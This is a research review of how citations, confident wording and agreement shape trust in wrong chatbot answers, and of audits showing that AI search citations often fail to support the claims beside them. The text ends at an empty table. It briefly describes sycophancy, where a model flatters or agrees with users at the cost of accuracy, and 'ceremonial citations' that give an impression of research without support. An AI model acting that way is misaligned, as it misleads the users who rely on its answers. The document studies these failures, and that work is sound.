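# How citations, fluent wording and agreement affect trust in wrong chatbot answers

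## What counts as misplaced trust in a chatbot answer, and how is it measured?

Trust in a chatbot answer is misplaced when a person believes or acts on an answer that is wrong. Chatbots are programs that use a large language model, a statistical model of text, to answer questions in conversational prose. People ask them about medicines, laws, news and schoolwork, usually because they do not know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a wrong one. Psychologists and computer scientists study which features of an answer lead to misplaced trust. They ask people how much they believe an answer, record whether people adopt it, and check whether people's final conclusions are correct. These methods can give conflicting results.

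### How a chatbot produces an answer

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, and it learns which words tend to follow others. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The software picks one, adds it to the answer, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This process doesn't check statements against a store of verified facts.

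A language model can write flawless sentences and still get facts wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain that models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, their analysis predicts that a model will give false dates for at least 20% of birthdays after its first stage of training. The false dates will be worded as fluently as true ones. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

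Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing a date correctly averages 0.1 points if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Developers who tune models to score well on such tests end up favouring specific, confident guesses.

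A generative search engine searches the web and then answers the query in prose based on the pages it finds, usually with links to them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Examples include Perplexity and the search functions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, all of which *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) covers. Google explains in its guidance for website owners that its model turns a question into several related searches. A question about a weedy lawn, for example, may lead to searches for herbicides, chemical-free weeding and prevention. The search system fetches pages, and the model uses them to write an answer with links to pages that support it.

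ChatGPT's citations show the reader only a small part of its search. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 80 questions 20 times each and recorded the data stream behind its web answers. With the GPT-5.5 Instant model, ChatGPT fetched about 23 main candidate pages per answer and cited six or seven. It never searched for the user's exact words. Nearly 45% of the candidate pages for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, so a person who asks twice may well see different links.

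A link also does not prove that the statement beside it came from that page. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* that some systems write the citations along with the answer, while others draft the answer first and then look for pages to attach. A cited page may therefore support a statement that the model would have made anyway. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation, and reports that up to 57% of citations in its experiment did not reflect real use of the cited document. This is less serious for readers than a cited page that does not support the claim, because a supporting page is useful wherever the claim came from. In a help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google tells users that the AI summaries in its search results "can and will make mistakes",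 and advises them to click the links and to check important information in more than one place.

A reader who does neither has to judge the answer by how it looks. Citations are the most obvious cue, since they suggest that the claims have a basis somewhere. Another cue is wording that is fluent, detailed and free of hedges, which are phrases such as "I think" or "this might be" that mark uncertainty. A third is agreement with what the user has already said. When a model agrees with, validates or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice, researchers call it sycophancy. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists all three among the features that may lead people to accept wrong output. All three can also be appropriate, since good links lead to evidence, some confidence is justified, and users are often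 right.

### Believing an answer and acting on it

Trust here means a person's stated belief that an answer or a system is accurate and dependable. Some researchers define it more broadly. For example, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of AI advisors, treats it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Reliance means acting on a chatbot's answer, for example by giving it as one's own. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance requires both accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones.

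Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so they need different measures. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, recommends measuring trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing what people do, and cautions that researchers may confuse the two.

The distinction between trust and reliance matters because the two often differ. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of its accuracy. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of AI's made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but turned to them less, partly because of social barriers. These are students' own accounts, but an experiment with a much simpler machine found a similar gap. Holland, Perry and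 Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people identify colours with an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The groups' trust did not differ, but their dependence on the aid followed its reliability.

Trust affects behaviour, but trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot and free use of the web, and logged the pages they visited. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their own characteristics, including their prior trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Even a better questionnaire would leave another problem, because someone may correctly believe that a chatbot is right four times in five, but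 that belief doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong.

### Ratings, agreement and final accuracy

Credibility ratings are the simplest measurement. A participant reads an answer and scores how credible it is. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) used a scale from 1 to 10. If researchers show some people an answer with links and others the same answer without links, a difference in the average rating shows that the links changed belief. Ratings work for almost any question, including those with no agreed answer, but they do not show what the person would do next. A higher rating is a mistake only if the answer did not deserve it, so researchers must also know which answers were right.

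Agreement is a measure of behaviour: researchers record whether a participant's final answer matches the chatbot's. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* and collected confidence ratings separately. Researchers usually measure overreliance as agreement with wrong answers, since a single figure for agreement with all answers cannot separate good reliance from bad.

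Even the split figure has a weakness, because a person may agree with the chatbot without having been influenced by it. Suppose someone already believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the chatbot repeats the error. The final answer counts as overreliance, although the person would have given it anyway. Researchers can get round this by asking for an answer before the advice as well as after it. They can then count how often people switch to the chatbot's answer. For numerical estimates they can compute the weight of advice:

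weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

A more refined approach counts only the cases where the person and the system disagree and one of them is right. Ten of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) use it. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong people who switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right people who keep their answer despite wrong advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures for 223 dermatologists who classified images of skin lesions. When the doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in 139 of 1,384 cases, about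 10%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, about 86%, so the problem was too little reliance on the AI. But these specialists had already committed to a diagnosis, and the two-step method fits less well when people come to a chatbot with no answer of their own.

The most common of these measurements, used in 16 of the 22 studies, was the accuracy of the person's final answer. It is also the closest to what matters in practice, which is whether people end up right. On its own, however, it does not show why accuracy rose, since accuracy can rise because people get better at spotting errors or because they accept more answers from a system that is usually right.

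All of these behavioural measures work best when an answer is either right or wrong. Real chatbot answers may contain nine accurate sentences and one false one, and a user may accept some of them, ask a follow-up question and ignore the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measures of agreement and switching miss much of this. Records of real conversations are more natural, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they preserve what users type next and reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions.

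### Accepting more answers versus telling right from wrong

A feature can lead readers to accept more wrong answers and still improve their overall accuracy. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A reader accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, which makes 80 sound judgements (70 correct acceptances and 10 correct rejections). After the chatbot's answers gain some persuasive feature, the reader accepts 78 right answers and 17 wrong ones. Sound judgements rise to 81 (78 correct acceptances and 3 correct rejections), even though the reader accepts seven more wrong answers than before.

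Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use signal detection theory to pull these effects apart. The hit rate, H, is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice accepted. Two quantities follow, where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. The value of c describes their general readiness to accept advice, with negative values showing a leaning towards accepting it and positive values a leaning towards rejecting it. The table applies both measures to the invented reader and adds two more cases: a blanket warning that makes the reader suspicious of everything, and a feature that exposes errors.

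| Invented case | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Sound judgements (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 70 | 10 | 80 | 1.15 | −0.58 |
| Persuasive feature | 78 | 17 | 81 | 0.92 | −1.50 |
| Blanket warning | 50 | 4 | 66 | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| Feature that exposes errors | 74 | 6 | 88 | 1.96 | −0.46 |

The blanket warning cuts overreliance by more than half but leaves the reader much worse off. It would look like a success in a study that reported only how many wrong answers people accepted.

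Something like the persuasive case can occur with real data. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets of people taking AI advice, mostly from specialised classifiers. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Accepting more of its advice would have helped them. Across all ten datasets, people who initially disagreed with the AI adopted its correct advice 34% of the time and its incorrect advice 20% of the time. They were too reluctant to accept advice and poor at telling correct advice from incorrect.

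Whether accepting more answers helps the reader depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the invented reader keeps the same habits but only half the answers are right, the persuasive feature cuts sound judgements from about 69 to 56 in 100. Kim and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues both set their chatbots to be right exactly half the time. This is a sensible way to collect enough errors to study, but average accuracy in such an experiment can make a persuasive feature look more harmful than it would be with a chatbot that is usually right.

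The count of sound judgements also weights every mistake equally. For a question about a drug dose, accepting a wrong answer may do far more damage than rejecting a right one. If each wrong answer accepted counts double, the invented reader's mistakes total 30 points with the plain answers (10 for the 10 right answers rejected, plus 20 for the 10 wrong ones accepted) and 36 with the persuasive ones.

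## Do citations raise trust even when they do not support the answer?

Adding links to a chatbot's answer tends to raise people's trust in it, though only slightly and not on every topic. It is less clear whether irrelevant or broken links do the same. The main evidence comes from two experiments in the spring of 2024. In one, people read answers from Google's AI search, and in the other, they asked ChatGPT their own questions. According to both papers' abstracts, even bad links raised trust, but the detailed results support this only weakly.

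### Why links might raise trust

Ding and colleagues, who ran the ChatGPT experiment, draw on two theories. One of them, social proof, is associated with the psychologist Robert Cialdini and holds that people are more likely to do something when they see others doing it. Ding and colleagues treat a citation as a form of social proof because it suggests that an outside source endorses the answer. This stretches the original idea, since whoever wrote the cited page has usually never seen the chatbot's answer, but a reader may still take the link as an endorsement.

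The idea of trust as anti-monitoring comes from the work of the philosopher Annette Baier. On this view, the more closely people watch someone, the less they trust them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, leaves the car at the garage instead of watching the repair. Links let readers monitor a chatbot by checking its claims. Ding and colleagues therefore predicted that the chance to check would raise trust even among readers who never used it, and that readers who did check would trust the answer less.

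Under either theory, a link can raise trust without anyone opening it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight young AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*. One gave a simpler explanation, that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". The same person had followed chatbot links to websites that did not exist.

### Google's answers with and without links

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) first measured how often Google searches return AI answers. In late 2024, they ran 11,372 real queries in each of seven countries. AI answers appeared for 51% of health queries and 56% of general knowledge queries, but only 5% of shopping queries.

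The researchers recruited 4,927 people in the United States and showed them Google's AI answers to nine queries. Five queries were about policy debates, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were about government policy on inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and the harms of climate change. The researchers left the text of the answers unchanged and randomly assigned each person to one of six versions of the page, including a plain version and one with clickable references.

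Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the score for bias and averaged the five ratings into a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend.

References raised the trust score by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121 points. A rise of 0.091 is equivalent to one reader in eleven rating the answer a full point higher while the others' ratings stay the same. In the main regression, the probability of a trust effect this large arising by chance is below 0.001. But the regression treats each person's nine ratings as independent, although someone who trusts one answer will tend to trust the next. To avoid this problem, Li and Aral also reshuffled people among the groups 500 times. Effects at least as large as those observed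 appeared in 3.0% of the reshuffles for trust and 4.4% for sharing, so the effects are probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the regression implies.

Li and Aral gave each person in the reference group three answers that contained an invalid link and compared these with answers whose links were all valid. An invalid link lowered trust by 0.021 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In three other groups, they applied the same random labels to answers without showing the labels or changing anything else on the page. They found drops of 0.012 to 0.028 points there, so the invalid links made no more difference than the unseen labels.

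Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated (made up by the model), but they tested this by replacing only one link in each answer. In five of the seven answers, the new link was broken, which a reader would normally discover only by clicking it. In the other two, it led to an irrelevant page. The result is good evidence that people overlook a single bad link, but it doesn't show how they would react to an answer whose links were all irrelevant. Even for a single irrelevant link, the estimate is so imprecise that the loss of trust could be larger than the whole gain from adding references.

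### Which topics and which readers?

References significantly raised trust and willingness to share on three of the nine topics: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and policy on inflation. They had no significant effect for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. The comparison for each topic uses one rating from each of about 1,600 people, so it could easily miss a small effect. In a test across all nine topics, the effect on trust varied by more than chance would explain, but there was no such evidence for sharing.

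References raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, more among people outside the technology industry than among those in it, and more among Democrats than among Republicans. How often people used AI made no significant difference.

The groups that responded most to references also trusted plain AI answers less than the same text presented as ordinary search results. References may therefore reassure people who start out sceptical. However, both comparisons use the same plain-answer group. If the Democrats in that group happened to give low ratings, Democrats would seem both more suspicious of AI answers and more impressed by references, even if neither was true.

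### How references compare with other designs

Li and Aral's other versions of the page show how modest the effect of references is. One group saw the text as an ordinary Google search snippet, and the researchers told them that AI had not created it. Another group first read a short account of how AI search works and its strengths and weaknesses. A third saw text highlighted in green where Google had found similar content elsewhere, and in orange where it had found conflicting content or none. The last group saw a line giving the percentage of users who had found the information helpful. The researchers made these percentages up, drawing at random from 65–95% for positive feedback and 5–35% for negative.

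The table gives the effects in points on the seven-point scales. The figures in brackets are the probabilities from the reshuffling check.

| Design | Compared with | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | Plain AI answer | +0.091 (0.030) | +0.121 (0.044) |
| Presented as ordinary search | Plain AI answer | +0.043 (0.272) | +0.141 (0.024) |
| Explanation of AI search | Plain AI answer | −0.011 (0.766) | +0.011 (0.852) |
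| Highlighting, both versions | Plain AI answer | −0.157 (below 0.01) | −0.179 (0.002) |
| User feedback, both versions | Plain AI answer | +0.018 (0.640) | +0.022 (0.676) |
| One invalid reference | All references valid | −0.021 (0.408) | −0.008 (0.820) |
| Orange highlighting only | Orange and green | −0.338 (below 0.01) | −0.490 (below 0.01) |
| Negative user feedback | Positive user feedback | −0.213 (below 0.01) | −0.286 (below 0.01) |

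Switching from positive to negative feedback changed trust more than twice as much as adding references did, although the feedback percentages were fictitious. Most of the drop in trust from highlighting came from the version that used only orange. Li and Aral used orange to mark claims that other web pages contradicted, so lower trust in those answers may have been justified. Their finding that people trust AI search less than ordinary search is shaky, because reshuffling the data produced a difference that large 27% of the time. The difference in willingness to share is better supported.

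People shown answers with references spent about six seconds longer on each page than people shown plain answers. Li and Aral found no sign that the extra time helped people notice invalid links.

### People's own questions to ChatGPT

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote the answers, and the researchers' software cut them to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five.

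The software added the citations after ChatGPT had written the answer. For valid citations, it searched Google with the answer and attached the top results. A "valid" citation was therefore a page that Google ranked as relevant, and it did not necessarily support every claim. For random citations, the software attached links from earlier participants' questions.

Answers with no citations had an average rating of 7.73, answers with one had 8.10, and answers with five had 8.17. Both cited groups scored significantly higher than the uncited group, but the difference between one citation and five was not significant. Ding and colleagues had expected five to do better, and suggest that one well-chosen citation may be enough to reassure people. This result fits better with the idea that readers value being able to check an answer than with the idea that they count citations as endorsements.

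In a regression that controlled for age, politics and other characteristics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than with none. The paper does not test whether this 0.13-point difference differs from zero. A rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings gives a margin of error of about 0.21 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because the calculation treats each person's ten ratings as independent. Random citations may therefore have had no effect on trust, or even slightly reduced it.

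The abstract nevertheless states that the increase in trust held even when citations were random. Near the end of the results, the paper compares random citations with none, but only for answers whose links participants had checked by moving the mouse over them. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations (p = 0.38). They are also an unusual sample, because people tended to check the answers they trusted less. The paper does not show that random citations raised trust above the level for no citations. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a later paper by Sohn, Hong and Park, nonetheless cites the study for the claim that a citation can raise trust even if its source is irrelevant.

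Participants' reactions to the links themselves are also unlikely to explain the lower trust in random citations. Each citation appeared as a bare number, and participants saw its web address only if they moved the mouse over it. They did this for about one answer in ten, so in the other nine the random and valid citations looked identical. Random links would have to have lowered trust by nearly three points on the checked answers to bring the overall average down by 0.27 points. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Much of the gap may come from chance differences between the 87 people who received random links and the 110 who received valid ones, or between the questions they asked.

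### Newer experiments on citations and topic

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had people choose the response they found more trustworthy, then measured how different kinds of explanation changed their view. Naming the sources raised trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions, as people largely ignored the sources on subjective ones.

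*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) found that citations did not significantly change trust in a chatbot's competence or morality. It analyzed responses from 66 liberal and conservative Americans, who read six chatbot answers on divisive subjects such as abortion and gun laws. The researchers had told ChatGPT to answer as a Democrat, an independent or a Republican, with three citations or none. Political agreement did significantly change trust. On a seven-point scale, readers rated answers that confirmed their politics about 0.55 points higher for competence than answers that challenged them. A study of this size can detect an effect of half a point, but it would probably miss one as small as the 0.091 points that Li and Aral measured.

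The two studies do agree on several subjects. Li and Aral also found no significant effect of references for gun control, immigration, healthcare or climate change, all of which the smaller study covered. Links may do little when people already hold firm views or when the answer depends on their values, but that doesn't explain all of Li and Aral's results. References had no significant effect on the factual question of how often adults need vaccines, yet they raised trust on the political question of civilian oversight of the police.

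Ding and colleagues found that people rated answers to political questions 0.31 points higher than other answers, and answers to factual questions 0.37 points higher than non-factual ones. They suggest that people phrased their political questions in ways that invited agreement. They did not test whether the effect of citations was different for political questions.

### Bad links and wrong answers

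Both 2024 experiments varied the quality of the links but not the correctness of the answers. Neither recorded whether people adopted an answer as their own, so the results do not directly measure overreliance.

Two of Li and Aral's nine answers accidentally contained errors. The inflation answer recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. References significantly raised trust in this answer, although one of them could have exposed the mistake. The vaccine answer gave too narrow an age range for a booster, and references did not significantly raise trust in it. The inflation result is from a single answer, but it is the closest either study comes to showing that citations raise trust in a wrong answer.

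Sohn and colleagues asked people whether they would adopt a chatbot's answers, half of which were deliberately wrong. When the chatbot expressed no doubt, participants adopted 63.3% of answers with a matching citation and 60.0% of those with an unrelated one. This was a pilot with six participants, and the rates combine right and wrong answers, so their similarity proves little. In a much larger experiment that also varied correctness, Kim and colleagues found that sources made people more confident in their own final answers.

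Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults, all regular users of AI, a screenshot of one chatbot answer each and varied whether the answer was correct. The answers were about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some were badly wrong, including advice to water the plant every day and to start the drug at five times the correct dose. The researchers added source icons, signs of high or low confidence, or both to the answers, except in a control group that saw the answer alone.

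People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at an average of 3.78 and 3.63 respectively on a five-point scale. Answers with source icons alone scored highest, at 3.79, but no two designs differed significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Source icons produced more trust than a numerical confidence score, but not significantly more than an answer with nothing attached.

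The researchers also compared how well the four designs that expressed confidence, including the one that also showed source icons, helped people separate right answers from wrong. They found no significant difference between the designs.

The participants saw only screenshots, so they could not open the sources, and they had no decision to make. Links may have more influence when people need to use the answer. After collecting the ratings, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right. Trust then depended heavily on correctness, and the differences in trust between the designs disappeared.

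## How often do the citations in AI search answers fail to support them?

Citations in AI search answers often fail to support the text, but how often depends heavily on the product, the question and the method of counting. In early 2023, citations failed to fully support about half the sentences from four generative search engines. In spring 2026, the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews failed to support 11% of the claims. Some of that difference may be real improvement, but the two studies used different questions and definitions of support.

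### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that its citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the statements they are attached to.

citation recall = fully supported statements ÷ all statements

citation precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations

Suppose an answer contains five statements and eight citations. If the citations fully support three of the statements, recall is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. If six citations support the statement beside them, precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%.

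If an engine attached every page on the web to every sentence, its recall would rise but its precision would drop sharply. It could raise its precision by citing one safe page and leaving the other sentences uncited, but its recall would fall.

Liu, Zhang and Liang set out these definitions in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). They treated each sentence as one statement and counted every sentence about the outside world, however obvious, leaving out only sentences such as an engine's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. A citation that supports part of a sentence counts towards precision only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does. For example, an answer may say that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, with a separate link for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but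 both citations count because the reader can confirm it by opening the two pages.

Neither measure shows whether an answer is true. Recall falls when a correct sentence has no link and rises when a sentence repeats a false claim from the page it cites.

### The 2023 baseline

Liu and colleagues ran 1,450 queries on each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained crowd workers compared the answers with the cited pages and rated how useful each answer seemed on a five-point scale.

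| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat, which often gave no citations, pulls the average recall down a long way. The other three engines average 65%.

YouChat also had the least precise citations and the highest usefulness rating, while Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest rating. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness and conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. But the four averages in the table are enough to reproduce that correlation, so it doesn't show that the answers rated more useful within any one engine had worse citations.

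Liu and colleagues attribute this to some engines copying from their sources. Copied text nearly always matches the page it came from, which raises precision, but it may not answer the question. Bing Chat's sentences overlapped most with their sources. When the researchers asked it whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited. An engine that copies less can write a more relevant answer, but its sources are then less likely to support it. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not test it by varying how much an engine copied.

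Recall also varied by question type, averaging 63.4% for Google queries with a short factual answer and 44.3% for the Oxford essay questions, which few web pages answer directly.

### Four ways a citation can fail

An AI search answer may cite an invented link that leads nowhere, a real page that does not support the claim, or a page that supports the claim but is a poor source. It may also leave a claim uncited.

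Invented links and pages that don't support the sentence lower precision. They also lower recall unless another citation supports the sentence. A missing citation lowers only recall. An unreliable source lowers neither measure if it supports the sentence.

A single answer can fail in several ways. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, the alliance of public broadcasters that coordinated it, describes what happened when Radio France staff asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini based part of its answer on a satirical radio segment, which it presented as fact. The link for that segment led to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. Gemini also attributed a claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it.

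### Invented links

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools in February 2025. Its researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

AI search tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. In the 200 tests of Grok 3, 154 citations led to error pages. More than half of Gemini's responses also contained invented or broken links. Tools other than Grok 3 and Gemini produced such links far less often.

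The 60% figure is weak evidence of how often citations fail in ordinary answers, because few people use a search tool to find the source of an excerpt and the researchers ran each query only once. An error page also doesn't prove that a tool invented the link, since publishers move and delete pages.

The EBU and BBC report that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also gave plausible but non-existent links in answers to ordinary news questions, including some to the broadcasters' own websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who reached an error page would think NRK had quietly removed a story. The study doesn't give a separate count of invented links.

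### Real pages that do not support the claim

For the same study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate falls to about 18%.

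Some answers cited pages that had little to do with the question. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, it listed nine VRT articles, including one on first-class train seats and another on a 2012 mumps outbreak. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without supporting the claims.

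The journalists' 31% includes answers with no sources and answers with attributions that nobody could verify, as well as answers whose cited pages did not support them. Each question also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would give.

The largest count of individual claims comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which collected 7,583 AI Overviews from 55,393 trending searches run between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An AI model split the Overviews into single factual claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the 98,020 claims, did not mention 7.0% and contradicted 2.7%. For the remaining 1.4%, the pages conflicted with one another. One Overview stated that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but a cited page explained that the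 spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

Overviews had an average of 1.4 unsupported claims each, but 42% had none. In about 3% of Overviews, more than half the claims were unsupported.

The true failure rate may be lower than 11%. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube, so they could not count any support those pages gave. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages had also changed before the researchers saved them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, largely because weather sites had updated their forecasts.

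As a check on the AI model, two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98. But the model missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of Overviews when it extracted claims, so the results don't cover everything that users read.

Health claims were supported more often than claims in any other category, at 94.8%, but about one in 19 still lacked support. The figure comes from only 74 Overviews on trending searches, so it may not hold for a patient's question about a rare condition or a combination of drugs.

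In a harder test, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on subjects such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. The questions were worded sometimes as a sceptic would ask them and sometimes as a believer would. Cited pages supported 86% of the factual statements from Perplexity, 85% from ChatGPT with GPT-5, 83% from ChatGPT with GPT-4o and 74% from Qwen Chat.

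A single AI model made these judgements and was given only the five short passages that best matched each statement, so it could miss support elsewhere on a page. When part of an answer had no citation of its own, the researchers checked it against every source in the answer, so their figures don't measure citation recall as Liu and colleagues define it.

### Poor sources

Among the sources with a credibility rating in Vykopal and colleagues' test, the share rated credible ranged from 71% for GPT-5 to 86% for Perplexity. Most of the rest had middling ratings, and only 1–2% had low credibility. But answers contain many links, so even a low rate can affect many conversations. About 14–15% of the ChatGPT conversations cited at least one disinformation site, compared with about 4% for Perplexity and Qwen Chat. On the war in Ukraine, the assistants cited disinformation sources about 130 times,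 and roughly three-quarters of these had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1. Those cited in Google's AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of search results, though the top result alone scored slightly higher than the Overviews' sources. The credibility of the sources was largely independent of how well the Overviews' claims were supported.

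Some cited pages appear to be AI-written. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The researchers could read 19,154 of the 26,266 cited pages, and Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged about 16% of those they could read. The reported shares were 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because it matches the number of flagged pages divided by all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those the researchers could not read.

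The overall figure depends on the accuracy of the detector, Pangram. It correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 AI texts in a controlled test. The researchers also ran it on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, and it did not flag 31%. If it missed AI-written cited pages at the same rate and never flagged human writing, the true share would be about 23%. But nobody confirmed that all 105 articles were AI-written, and the human texts in the controlled test dated from before 2022. The detector may be less accurate on recent pages whose human authors used AI to tidy their prose.

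An AI-written page is also not necessarily wrong. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check the accuracy of the flagged pages, some of which came from government websites and a medical research archive. A link to such a page can still mislead readers, because it looks like independent evidence but may lead only to another model's unchecked text.

### Claims with no citation

Allaham and Diakopoulos found no citations in 8.8% of answers. The share was highest for health questions, at nearly 12%, and lowest for politics, at about 6%. These figures leave out answers that cite sources for some claims but not others, which may be more misleading. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Perplexity also named five of his children. It gave no source for the names but cited CBC elsewhere in the answer. EBU and BBC note that readers might assume the names came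 from CBC too.

An answer may lack citations because the product never searched the web. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of research on AI search, describes an audit in which ChatGPT answered without searching in 57.8% of runs. An audit that discards such answers measures citation quality only for the answers that have citations.

### Why the figures do not form a trend

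Read in order of date, the main audits seem to show rapid progress after a bad start to 2025. But each counted something different.

| Audit | Date of answers | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
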